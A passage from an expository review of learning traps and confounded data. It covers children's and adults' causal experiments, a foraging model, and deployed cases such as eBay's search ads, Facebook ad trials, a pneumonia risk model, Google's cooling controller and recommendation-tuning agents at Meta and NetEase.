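When adults and children were shown the evidence the other group usually sees, the adults mostly avoided the one-feature rule and the children mostly adopted it. If adults had fallen into the trap because they were worse at inferring two-feature rules, seeing the fourth kind would not have helped them so much. The difference in Studies 1 to 3 therefore seems to come mainly from how much people explored. The children did somewhat better than the adults with either kind of evidence. This could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a modest difference in inference.

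People who saw only three kinds of block made no logical error in choosing the simpler rule, because both rules fitted everything they had seen. But more than half of the adults who saw all four kinds also failed to give the correct rule, so missing evidence can't be the whole explanation. Bordalo (2025), in *Discussion of “Limits of Learning”*, makes a similar objection to explanations based on exploration alone. He describes an experiment in which people had to judge from a test result whether someone had a rare disease. They knew how rare the disease was and how accurate the test was, and saw the right answer after each judgement, but still neglected the disease's rarity for up to 200 rounds. People who received no statistics formed more accurate beliefs, perhaps because they paid more attention to the answers.

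### What exploration cost the children

The children's better knowledge did not earn them more rewards. In Study 3, the younger children finished with an average of 8.75 stickers, the older ones with 10.53, and the adults with 11.16 stars, out of 16. Even in the last part of Study 4, after the researchers had told everyone which blocks were zaffs, the children still tested 57% of the bad blocks, compared with 7% for the adults. Liquin and Gopnik suggest that children may enjoy making the machine respond, no matter how it does so.

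Whether a test is worthwhile depends on how long the learner can use the result. Each kind of block appeared four times. Suppose a player thinks that an untried kind has a probability p of being a zaff. Testing it when it first appears earns up to 4 stars if it is a zaff and loses 2 if it isn't, so the test pays on average if

4p > 2(1 − p)

that is, if p is more than one-third. On the last appearance, p has to be more than two-thirds. The adults' caution was therefore not very costly in such a short game.

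The same justification doesn't apply to Li and colleagues' version of the bee game. Each player met 32 bees with each combination of the two relevant features. A test could earn up to 32 points or lose 3, so it was worthwhile if the bee had more than about a 9% chance of being friendly. Even so, 39% of players who saw results only for the bees they approached ended up with a one-feature rule.

### Why good learners get trapped

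A learner can fall into the trap without making any mistake. Meacham and Bergstrom (2018) prove this in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* with an imaginary fox that decides whether to dig up each burrow it finds. Digging up a rabbit is worth 1, digging up a badger is worth −1, and walking away is worth 0. Badgers occupy a quarter of burrows in a good environment and three-quarters in a bad one. At first the fox considers the two environments equally likely.

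Each badger triples the odds that the environment is bad, and each rabbit divides them by three. After a single badger, the chance of a bad environment is 75% and the next dig will lose 0.25 on average. The fox should dig anyway, because it may learn that the environment is good and benefit for the rest of its life. But if the fox has a 5% chance of dying at each step, it should stop for good once it has met two more badgers than rabbits, which puts the chance of a bad environment at 90%.

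In a good environment, the probability that badgers ever get two ahead is

(1/4 ÷ 3/4)² = 1/9

About 11% of perfectly rational foxes in good environments wrongly conclude that badgers are common and never dig again. In bad environments, only 0.2% of foxes wrongly believe that badgers are rare, because a fox that is too bold keeps digging and meeting badgers. If foxes followed a more optimistic rule, fewer would wrongly give up digging, but they would earn less on average.

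Li and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in people by reversing the payoffs of the bee game, so that a quarter of the bees earned players 3 points and the rest lost them 1. Players with a one-feature rule now approached too many bees instead of too few, and they lost a point on half the bees they approached. Among players who used either a one-feature rule or the correct rule, the odds of using the correct one were about eight times as high as in the original game. Li and colleagues think that frequent losses make people pay more attention. A simpler explanation is that players with the wrong rule now kept seeing evidence against it.

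### Choosing tests and watching them

Seeing the right evidence may not be enough to learn what causes an outcome if someone else chose that evidence. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, 306 adults had to work out which of four objects were "nexioms" that could switch on a machine. The machine needed only one nexiom for half of the participants, and all the nexioms at once for the other half. A third of the participants were active learners, who tested any objects they liked and stopped when they were ready. Another third were observers, each yoked to an active learner, so that they saw exactly that person's tests and results. The rest proposed their own tests but saw the results of an active learner's tests instead.

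These were the accuracies when the machine needed all the nexioms:

| Group | Named exactly the right objects | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Active learners | 69% | 82% |
| Observers | 45% | 69% |
| Proposers | 12% | 57% |

The active learners also did best when one nexiom was enough, though that version was easier for everyone. Earlier studies found that adults were worse than young children at learning rules that require several causes to act together, but those studies showed everyone a fixed set of demonstrations. Most of the active adults in this experiment succeeded.

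Observers and active learners had the same evidence, so a learning trap does not explain the observers' lower scores. Unlike observers, active learners can test the idea they currently have in mind and run another test if they are still unsure. The gap of 24 percentage points in naming the objects is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 13-point gap in choosing the rule could be.

The proposers did about as well as chance. Random guessing would identify the right two of the four objects 17% of the time and the right rule 50% of the time. The paper concludes that people need to see the results of the tests they chose. But a proposer who connected someone else's results with their own tests would be reasoning from false data, so the proposers' low scores don't show that planning a test is useless in itself.

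Six language models in the study also attempted the same task and chose their own tests. The table shows how often each learner found both the right objects and the right rule.

| Learner | All nexioms needed | One nexiom enough |
|---|---|---|
| People (active learners) | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 33% | 100% |
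| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 4% | 46% |

The paper emphasises that even strong models generally did worse than the top human performers when the machine needed all the nexioms. But it defines top performers as people who got everything right, and GPT-5, which is no longer among the strongest models, did better than the average person. Every model chose its own tests, so the comparison doesn't measure how much worse a model would do if it watched someone else's tests instead.

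### Acting every time

People can also misjudge an action because they take it too often. In research on the illusion of control, people try to bring about an outcome that happens equally often whether they act or not. Those who act almost every time tend to overrate their influence, because they rarely see what happens when they don't act.

Suppose a light comes on in 75% of rounds whatever a person does, and the person presses a button in 95 rounds out of 100. The light follows about 71 of the presses. Only the other five rounds show what happens without a press. More than a third of the time, the light will come on in at most three of those five, and pressing will seem to help by about 15 percentage points or more. About a quarter of the time, it will come on in all five, and pressing will seem to make the light less likely. Having so few rounds without a press would alone cause errors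 in both directions. People probably lean towards overrating the button because they remember the many times the light came on after they pressed it.

If the outcome has probability p in either case, the standard error of the estimated effect is

√(p(1 − p) · (1/n₁ + 1/n₀))

where n₁ is the number of rounds with the action and n₀ the number without it. For a fixed total, the error is smallest when the two numbers are equal. Someone who acts 95% of the time needs about 526 rounds to learn as much as someone who acts half the time learns in 100. Someone who acts every time never learns the effect, because n₀ stays at zero.

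The fox that digs too often soon discovers its mistake only because it knows that walking away is worth 0, whereas the person with the button doesn't already know what happens without a press. Measuring an action's effect means comparing what happens with and without it, so a learner that doesn't already know one side needs experience of both acting and not acting. It needs this in each kind of situation where the effect might differ, as the untried spotted bees show.

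The mistake a cautious learner makes therefore depends on which option it considers safe. If an agent leaves its server alone whenever it is unsure, and restarts would help, it is like the trapped beekeeper. If it considers restarting the safe choice, it is like the person who presses the button every time.

### How far this applies to artificial agents

In 2018 Rich and Gureckis described learning traps as a limit on machines as well as people. The simulations in their 2015 paper show when that is likely. They ran a similar game on ALCOVE, a computer model of how people learn categories, which gradually pays more attention to features that help it predict results. They varied which results the model received and whether it could change its attention:

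- When it saw results only for the objects it approached, it fell into the trap and stayed there.
- When it saw every result, it quickly reached the best possible score.
- When it saw results only for the objects it approached but could not change its attention, it nearly reached the best score, although it was slower to learn which objects to avoid.
- When it saw as few results as in the first case, but for randomly chosen objects, it did not develop the lasting bias.

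The last result is encouraging for agents under a safety constraint, because a limit on the number of trials need not create a trap if chance decides which objects the agent tries. It is also more evidence that the trap comes from letting current beliefs determine what the learner sees. The experiments with traffic lights and mazes showed that artificial agents can develop similar habits when they explore too little.

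Rich and Gureckis also tried giving each object features of its own, so the model would generalise less from one object to another. This helped only slightly after four rounds of 16 objects, but after 20 rounds the model did almost as well as one that saw every result. An agent that has to learn from a few dangerous trials may not get that many rounds.

The human experiments provide little evidence about confounding because visible features fully determined the results in the bee and block games. Anyone who tried every kind of object had enough information to find the correct rule, unlike an agent with a confounded log. The disadvantage of watching someone else's tests may also not apply to machines, since a statistical program gets the same answer from the same data regardless of who collected them.

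Most of the people in these experiments were free to explore and chose not to, whereas a safety constraint removes that choice. The closest human parallel to a constrained agent is the half of the participants in Study 4 who never saw the fourth kind of block. Most of them adopted a one-feature rule, although the evidence fitted the correct rule equally well. A program can avoid committing to one rule by keeping every rule that fits its data, as the algorithms for choosing experiments do. It still couldn't determine whether the fourth kind was a zaff, but it could report to its operators that it needed to test a block of that kind.

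## Records from deployed systems

Companies and hospitals have sometimes found that a decision they made, or nearly made, relied on a factor that was correlated with the outcome but didn't cause it. Their records show how much money such mistakes lost or how many deaths they would have caused, and how much of the error a limited experiment could correct.

### Advertising to people who were coming anyway

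For years eBay paid search engines to show its ads beside their ordinary results. Sales were higher where and when it spent more, but people who search for a product often already intend to buy it. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report experiments that eBay ran to measure the ads' effect on sales.

In one experiment, eBay stopped paying for ads on Yahoo and MSN for searches that included its own name, such as "ebay shoes", and kept paying for them on Google for comparison. Free links replaced 99.5% of the lost clicks, and the ads had no measurable short-term benefit.

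For other searches, eBay switched off its Google ads in about 30% of US market areas for about two months. Blake and colleagues compared the result with estimates from earlier records of spending and sales:

| Method | Share of revenue due to the ads | Return on spending |
|---|---|---|
| Past data, unadjusted | 76% | 4,173% |
| Past data, adjusted for area and date | 31% | 1,632% |
| Switching the ads off | 0.7% | −63% |

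The return is the extra revenue minus the cost of the ads, divided by that cost. In the experiment, the ads brought in about $19 million of extra revenue, based on total revenue of $2.88 billion, and cost $51 million, so eBay lost 63 cents per dollar spent. The 95% interval for the return is −124% to −3%. The ads therefore very probably lost money, though they may have raised sales by as much as 1.7%, or not at all.

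Adjusting for area and date removed more than half of the ads' apparent effect, but the estimate was still more than 40 times too high because eBay's records didn't include what each person already intended to buy. The ads influenced new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on ads for frequent customers, who would have bought anyway.

The confounded estimate also made the experiment look dangerous. A manager who believed the adjusted figure would have expected to lose nearly a third of sales wherever the ads were turned off, and might reasonably have refused to try it. When eBay ran the experiment, it saved more on ads than it lost in sales.

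### Adjustment compared with randomised trials

eBay's records were fairly crude, so an agent with better data might do better. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested this with 663 randomised comparisons from Facebook, which between them measured 1,673 outcomes. They had more than 5,000 facts about each user, including age, interests, recent activity and Facebook's own prediction of how the user would respond to the ad.

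In each trial, Facebook randomly divided the target audience into a test group, whose members could see the ad, and a control group, whose members could not. When the ad won an auction to be shown to a control user, Facebook showed the runner-up ad instead. In the test group, typically only 77% of users saw the ad. Those who did were more active online, and Facebook's software had often chosen them because they seemed likely to respond.

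Gordon and colleagues imitated an advertiser without an experiment by discarding the control group and comparing users in the test group who saw the ad with those who didn't. They adjusted for recorded differences between these users with matching and double machine learning. Matching puts users with similar estimated chances of seeing the ad into groups, then compares exposed and unexposed users within each group. Double machine learning uses prediction errors, as Deoxys did for server repairs.

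They express an ad's effect as lift, the percentage by which it raises the number of people who respond. These are the median lifts:

| Outcome | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Errors of this size could easily reverse a decision. Suppose people who saw a campaign's ads spent $1,050,000, and the campaign cost $100,000. With a lift of 5%, the ads brought in $50,000 of that spending, less than they cost. With a lift of 24%, they would have brought in about $203,000, and with 64%, about $410,000.

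The double machine learning estimates differed significantly from the trial's result for 75% of the outcomes, and the matching estimates did for 89%. Sampling error alone would produce such a difference only about 5% of the time. For final steps, the typical error was 57 percentage points with double machine learning and 56 with matching, though the median lift was only 5%.

Both adjustment methods still came closer to the trial than a plain comparison did in roughly four cases out of five. But the remaining errors varied too much for an advertiser to correct them by dividing every estimate by the same number. Among page-view outcomes where the trials found lifts of around 127%, the middle half of the machine-learning estimates ran from −27% to 930%.

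Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. A program with known inputs chose the ads, as a program had chosen the repairs that Deoxys studied. Microsoft had recorded its program's inputs, but Facebook didn't keep the details of each auction, such as the competing bids. Storing them for billions of auctions a day would be expensive, and running a trial is often cheaper. Even a large log can therefore lack the information an agent would need to learn from it.

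### Patients who survived because of their treatment

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a US health care project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to hospitalize. Patients with a high predicted risk of death would be admitted, and the rest would be treated at home.

Neural networks predicted most accurately which pneumonia patients would die. On one dataset, 86% of the time they ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. But another program in the project, which learned readable rules, had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

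The pattern was real. Doctors considered pneumonia so dangerous for people with asthma that they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner. A program that used this pattern to send them home would have removed the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

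Suppose 5% of asthma patients die under the usual intensive treatment and 20% would die at home. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts 5%. If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, 15 more of every 100 asthma patients will die. The model estimates P(death | asthma), but the hospital needs P(death | asthma, do(send home)) to make this decision.

Adjusting for treatment would require records of similar asthma patients who went home, and there may have been few or none. A hospital could collect such records only by sending home patients its doctors believed were in danger. Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical. Keeping everyone in hospital also has risks, because hospitals expose patients to infections, and low-risk patients are safer at home.

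The project chose logistic regression over the neural networks. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it. The researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma too, but they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what other mistakes of this kind they contained. For example, if pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, a network might have learned to send them home.

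Editing the model's weight for asthma can stop it from counting asthma as a sign of lower risk, but the records still don't show how dangerous asthma is for patients at home. Setting the weight to zero treats asthma as if it made no difference, which still understates that risk. Raising it above zero requires a doctor to judge how dangerous asthma is. Deleting the asthma column and retraining might not help either, because the records also list wheezing, which the model could use as a proxy for asthma.

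No patient was treated according to the networks' advice, so the case shows a danger that people caught before it caused any deaths.

### Three hours of random changes

Some systems tolerate small experiments. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues built a program to run the cooling on a server floor at a large Google data centre. It controlled the fans and water valves of dozens of cooling units. It had to keep temperature and air pressure close to their targets, and overheating could damage the servers.

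Google had plenty of records from the old controllers, but those controllers had kept conditions too steady for the records to be informative. They adjusted each unit so that the air leaving it stayed a fixed amount warmer than the water entering it. If the servers produced more heat, a controller might open the valve from 40% to 80%, keeping the air at almost the same temperature. A learner that saw the valve move while the temperature hardly changed might conclude that the valve has no effect, although the valve was holding the temperature steady. Lazic and colleagues warn that a model trained on such records may learn the old controllers' rule instead of the effect of the controls.

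They therefore let the new program change the controls at random for three hours. Every 30 seconds, each fan speed and valve position u moved by a random amount v:

u_next = max(u_min, min(u_max, u + v))

The researchers took the limits u_min and u_max from settings that the old controllers had used safely. They also capped the size of v, because sudden large changes can wear out the equipment. If a valve may open between 40% and 80%, and v can be at most 5 points in either direction, a draw of +4 moves a valve at 78% only to 80%. This is cruder than the safe-set methods described earlier, since the limits stayed fixed and the method didn't require proof that a new setting was safe.

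To find out what the random changes were worth, they trained the same kind of model on three sets of data and let each version run the cooling for about a day:

| Training data | Time on target | Cost while on target |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours of random changes | 85.8% | 110.2 |
| A week of the old controllers' records | 77.2% | 117.9 |
| 3 hours of choosing whatever looked best | 87.9% | 140.4 |

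The score combines fan power and water use in arbitrary units, and lower is better. The model trained on random changes scored about 7% lower than the one trained on old records, which had 56 times as much data. It scored 22% lower than the model trained on data from a program that always chose what looked best. That program was free to act and varied its settings more than the old controllers did, but it never made a change in order to learn.

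The comparison between the models was not randomised. Each model ran on a different day, and the third had warmer cooling water. Lazic and colleagues therefore compared costs at similar water temperatures and server loads. The model trained on random changes was cheapest in all four combinations, so the ranking is probably right, though one day each is little evidence for the exact differences. They estimate a saving of about 9% of the floor's cooling costs compared with the old controllers, which were still cheaper when the water was cool and the load was low.

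Three hours were enough because the system responds within minutes and running a server slightly warm does no lasting harm. Rare conditions, such as an unusual heatwave, might require more exploration, but the experiment didn't test this.

Operators of other buildings have been less willing to let a program experiment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a controller that Luo and colleagues trained on existing records in 2022 because exploring in a live building would be expensive and unsafe. In live tests, the controller screened out some actions, chose mainly by predicted energy use and explored only occasionally. It cut energy use by 13% in a mixed-use building and 9% at a university's cooling plant. These results don't show that existing records alone would have been enough, because the controller did explore a little and its records may have been more varied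 than Google's.

### Language-model agents on live services

Companies have begun to let language-model agents adjust the systems that recommend videos and posts. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that decides how many candidate videos a video service takes from each of its recommendation sources. The agent may change each source's share only within set limits, and a separate program keeps the total within a fixed budget.

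Every three days, the agent checks how many videos each source supplied and how many of those were watched, then shifts its allocation from weak sources to strong ones. These figures can be misleading in the same way as eBay's sales records. If two sources supply the same popular videos, both look valuable, although the service would lose little by cutting one of them.

The agent corrected its choices using results from randomised comparisons with ordinary users. In the first round, its changes slightly raised watch time but had no clear effect on the number of viewing sessions. In the second, it shifted budget more aggressively, with no measurable effect. After several more cycles of refinement, it raised sessions by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15% in a test on millions of users, without increasing the cost of running the service.

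These tests measured each new set of shares as a whole, so they don't show which change helped. Between tests, the agent estimates its effect by comparing the days before a change with the days after. With a three-day cycle, that can mean comparing weekdays with a weekend, and the difference in viewing could easily hide an effect of 0.16%. Azhar and colleagues didn't compare the agent with one that had wider limits, so their results can't show how much the limits reduced its performance.

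*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a system at NetEase, a Chinese games company, that improves recommendations in the company's gaming-community app. Its agents may rewrite designated parts of the recommendation model and test the results on stored data as often as their computing budget allows, but engineers decide which versions to test on real users and which to launch. The system completed 1,586 evaluations on stored data, and the paper reports gains with real users from nine launches.

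The system's designers found a weakness, which they call the "KEEP ratchet", in the part that ran without human approval. That part adopted any change that raised the score on stored data by enough in a single run, and used the changed model as the starting point for later work. But scores also vary by chance from run to run. If the standard deviation of that variation were 0.0006, about 5% of useless changes (about 75 in 1,586) would pass a threshold of 0.001. As the system adopted them, its recorded score would climb without the model improving.

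The system adopted about 4% of changes in one part of the app and 5% in the other. Nobody had measured how much the score varied by chance, so we can't tell from the records how many of those improvements were real. A safer version would repeat a promising run before adopting the change, to guard against luck. But only a test on users can show whether a change that improves the score on stored data also improves the service.

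### Mistakes that leave no record

We know about eBay's mistake because eBay switched its ads off. According to *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019), most firms don't or can't measure their ads by experiment, and rely instead on data their business already produces. This avoids the cost of withholding ads from some people. But if such a firm is making eBay's mistake, sales will keep following its ads and its reports will keep showing a high return, so no one can tell from its records alone whether the ads work.

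Other patterns in the pneumonia data went unnoticed for about two decades. When Caruana and colleagues applied a newer, readable method to the 14,199 patients in one of the original datasets, it also rated a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease as signs of low risk. They suspect the same explanation, that these patients received earlier or more intensive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference summary, reports a similar pattern for heart disease and suggests that the neural network of the 1990s had learned these patterns too. Nobody noticed them at the time because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them. If the asthma rule had also been missing, the hospital project might have used the network.

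We can't work out how often deployed systems act on correlates by counting known cases, because we only read about a mistake if the organisation tests its decision and publishes the result. Suppose 1,000 organisations each base a decision on a log. If 100 of them are wrong and half of those test and publish, we will read about 50 mistakes. If 500 are wrong and a tenth of those test and publish, we will also read about 50.

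Selective testing and reporting can bias the record in either direction. Organisations are more likely to test a decision they already doubt, which makes mistakes look more common than they are. They may also withhold embarrassing results, which makes mistakes look rarer. The NetEase records, for example, describe nine launches with gains but omit the number of versions that disappointed when engineers tested them on users. They also lack complete links between the tests on stored data and the tests on users, so Zhang and colleagues can't calculate how often a gain on stored data led to a gain with users.

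The Facebook study comes closest to measuring a rate, because Gordon and colleagues drew their trials at random from the platform's large US experiments, regardless of how well adjustment had worked. Its 75% figure is how often one method disagreed with a trial among advertisers who had chosen to experiment, and Gordon and colleagues warn that other advertisers probably differ. They also made the adjusted estimates themselves, after the campaigns, so the figure doesn't show how often a wrong estimate leads someone to a wrong decision.

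Harmful actions are easier to notice in a system's records than missed improvements. If the hospital had sent asthma patients home, their deaths would have appeared in later records, and a doctor might have seen the pattern. If Google had kept its old controllers, its logs would have shown a server floor at the right temperature, but not that cooling it could cost 9% less.

To estimate the true rate of mistakes, someone would have to pick decisions at random, including ones that nobody doubts, and test each of them. That is feasible for decisions about ads and cooling fans. But testing decisions like the one about asthma patients could kill people, so the survey would have to leave out some of the mistakes that matter most.
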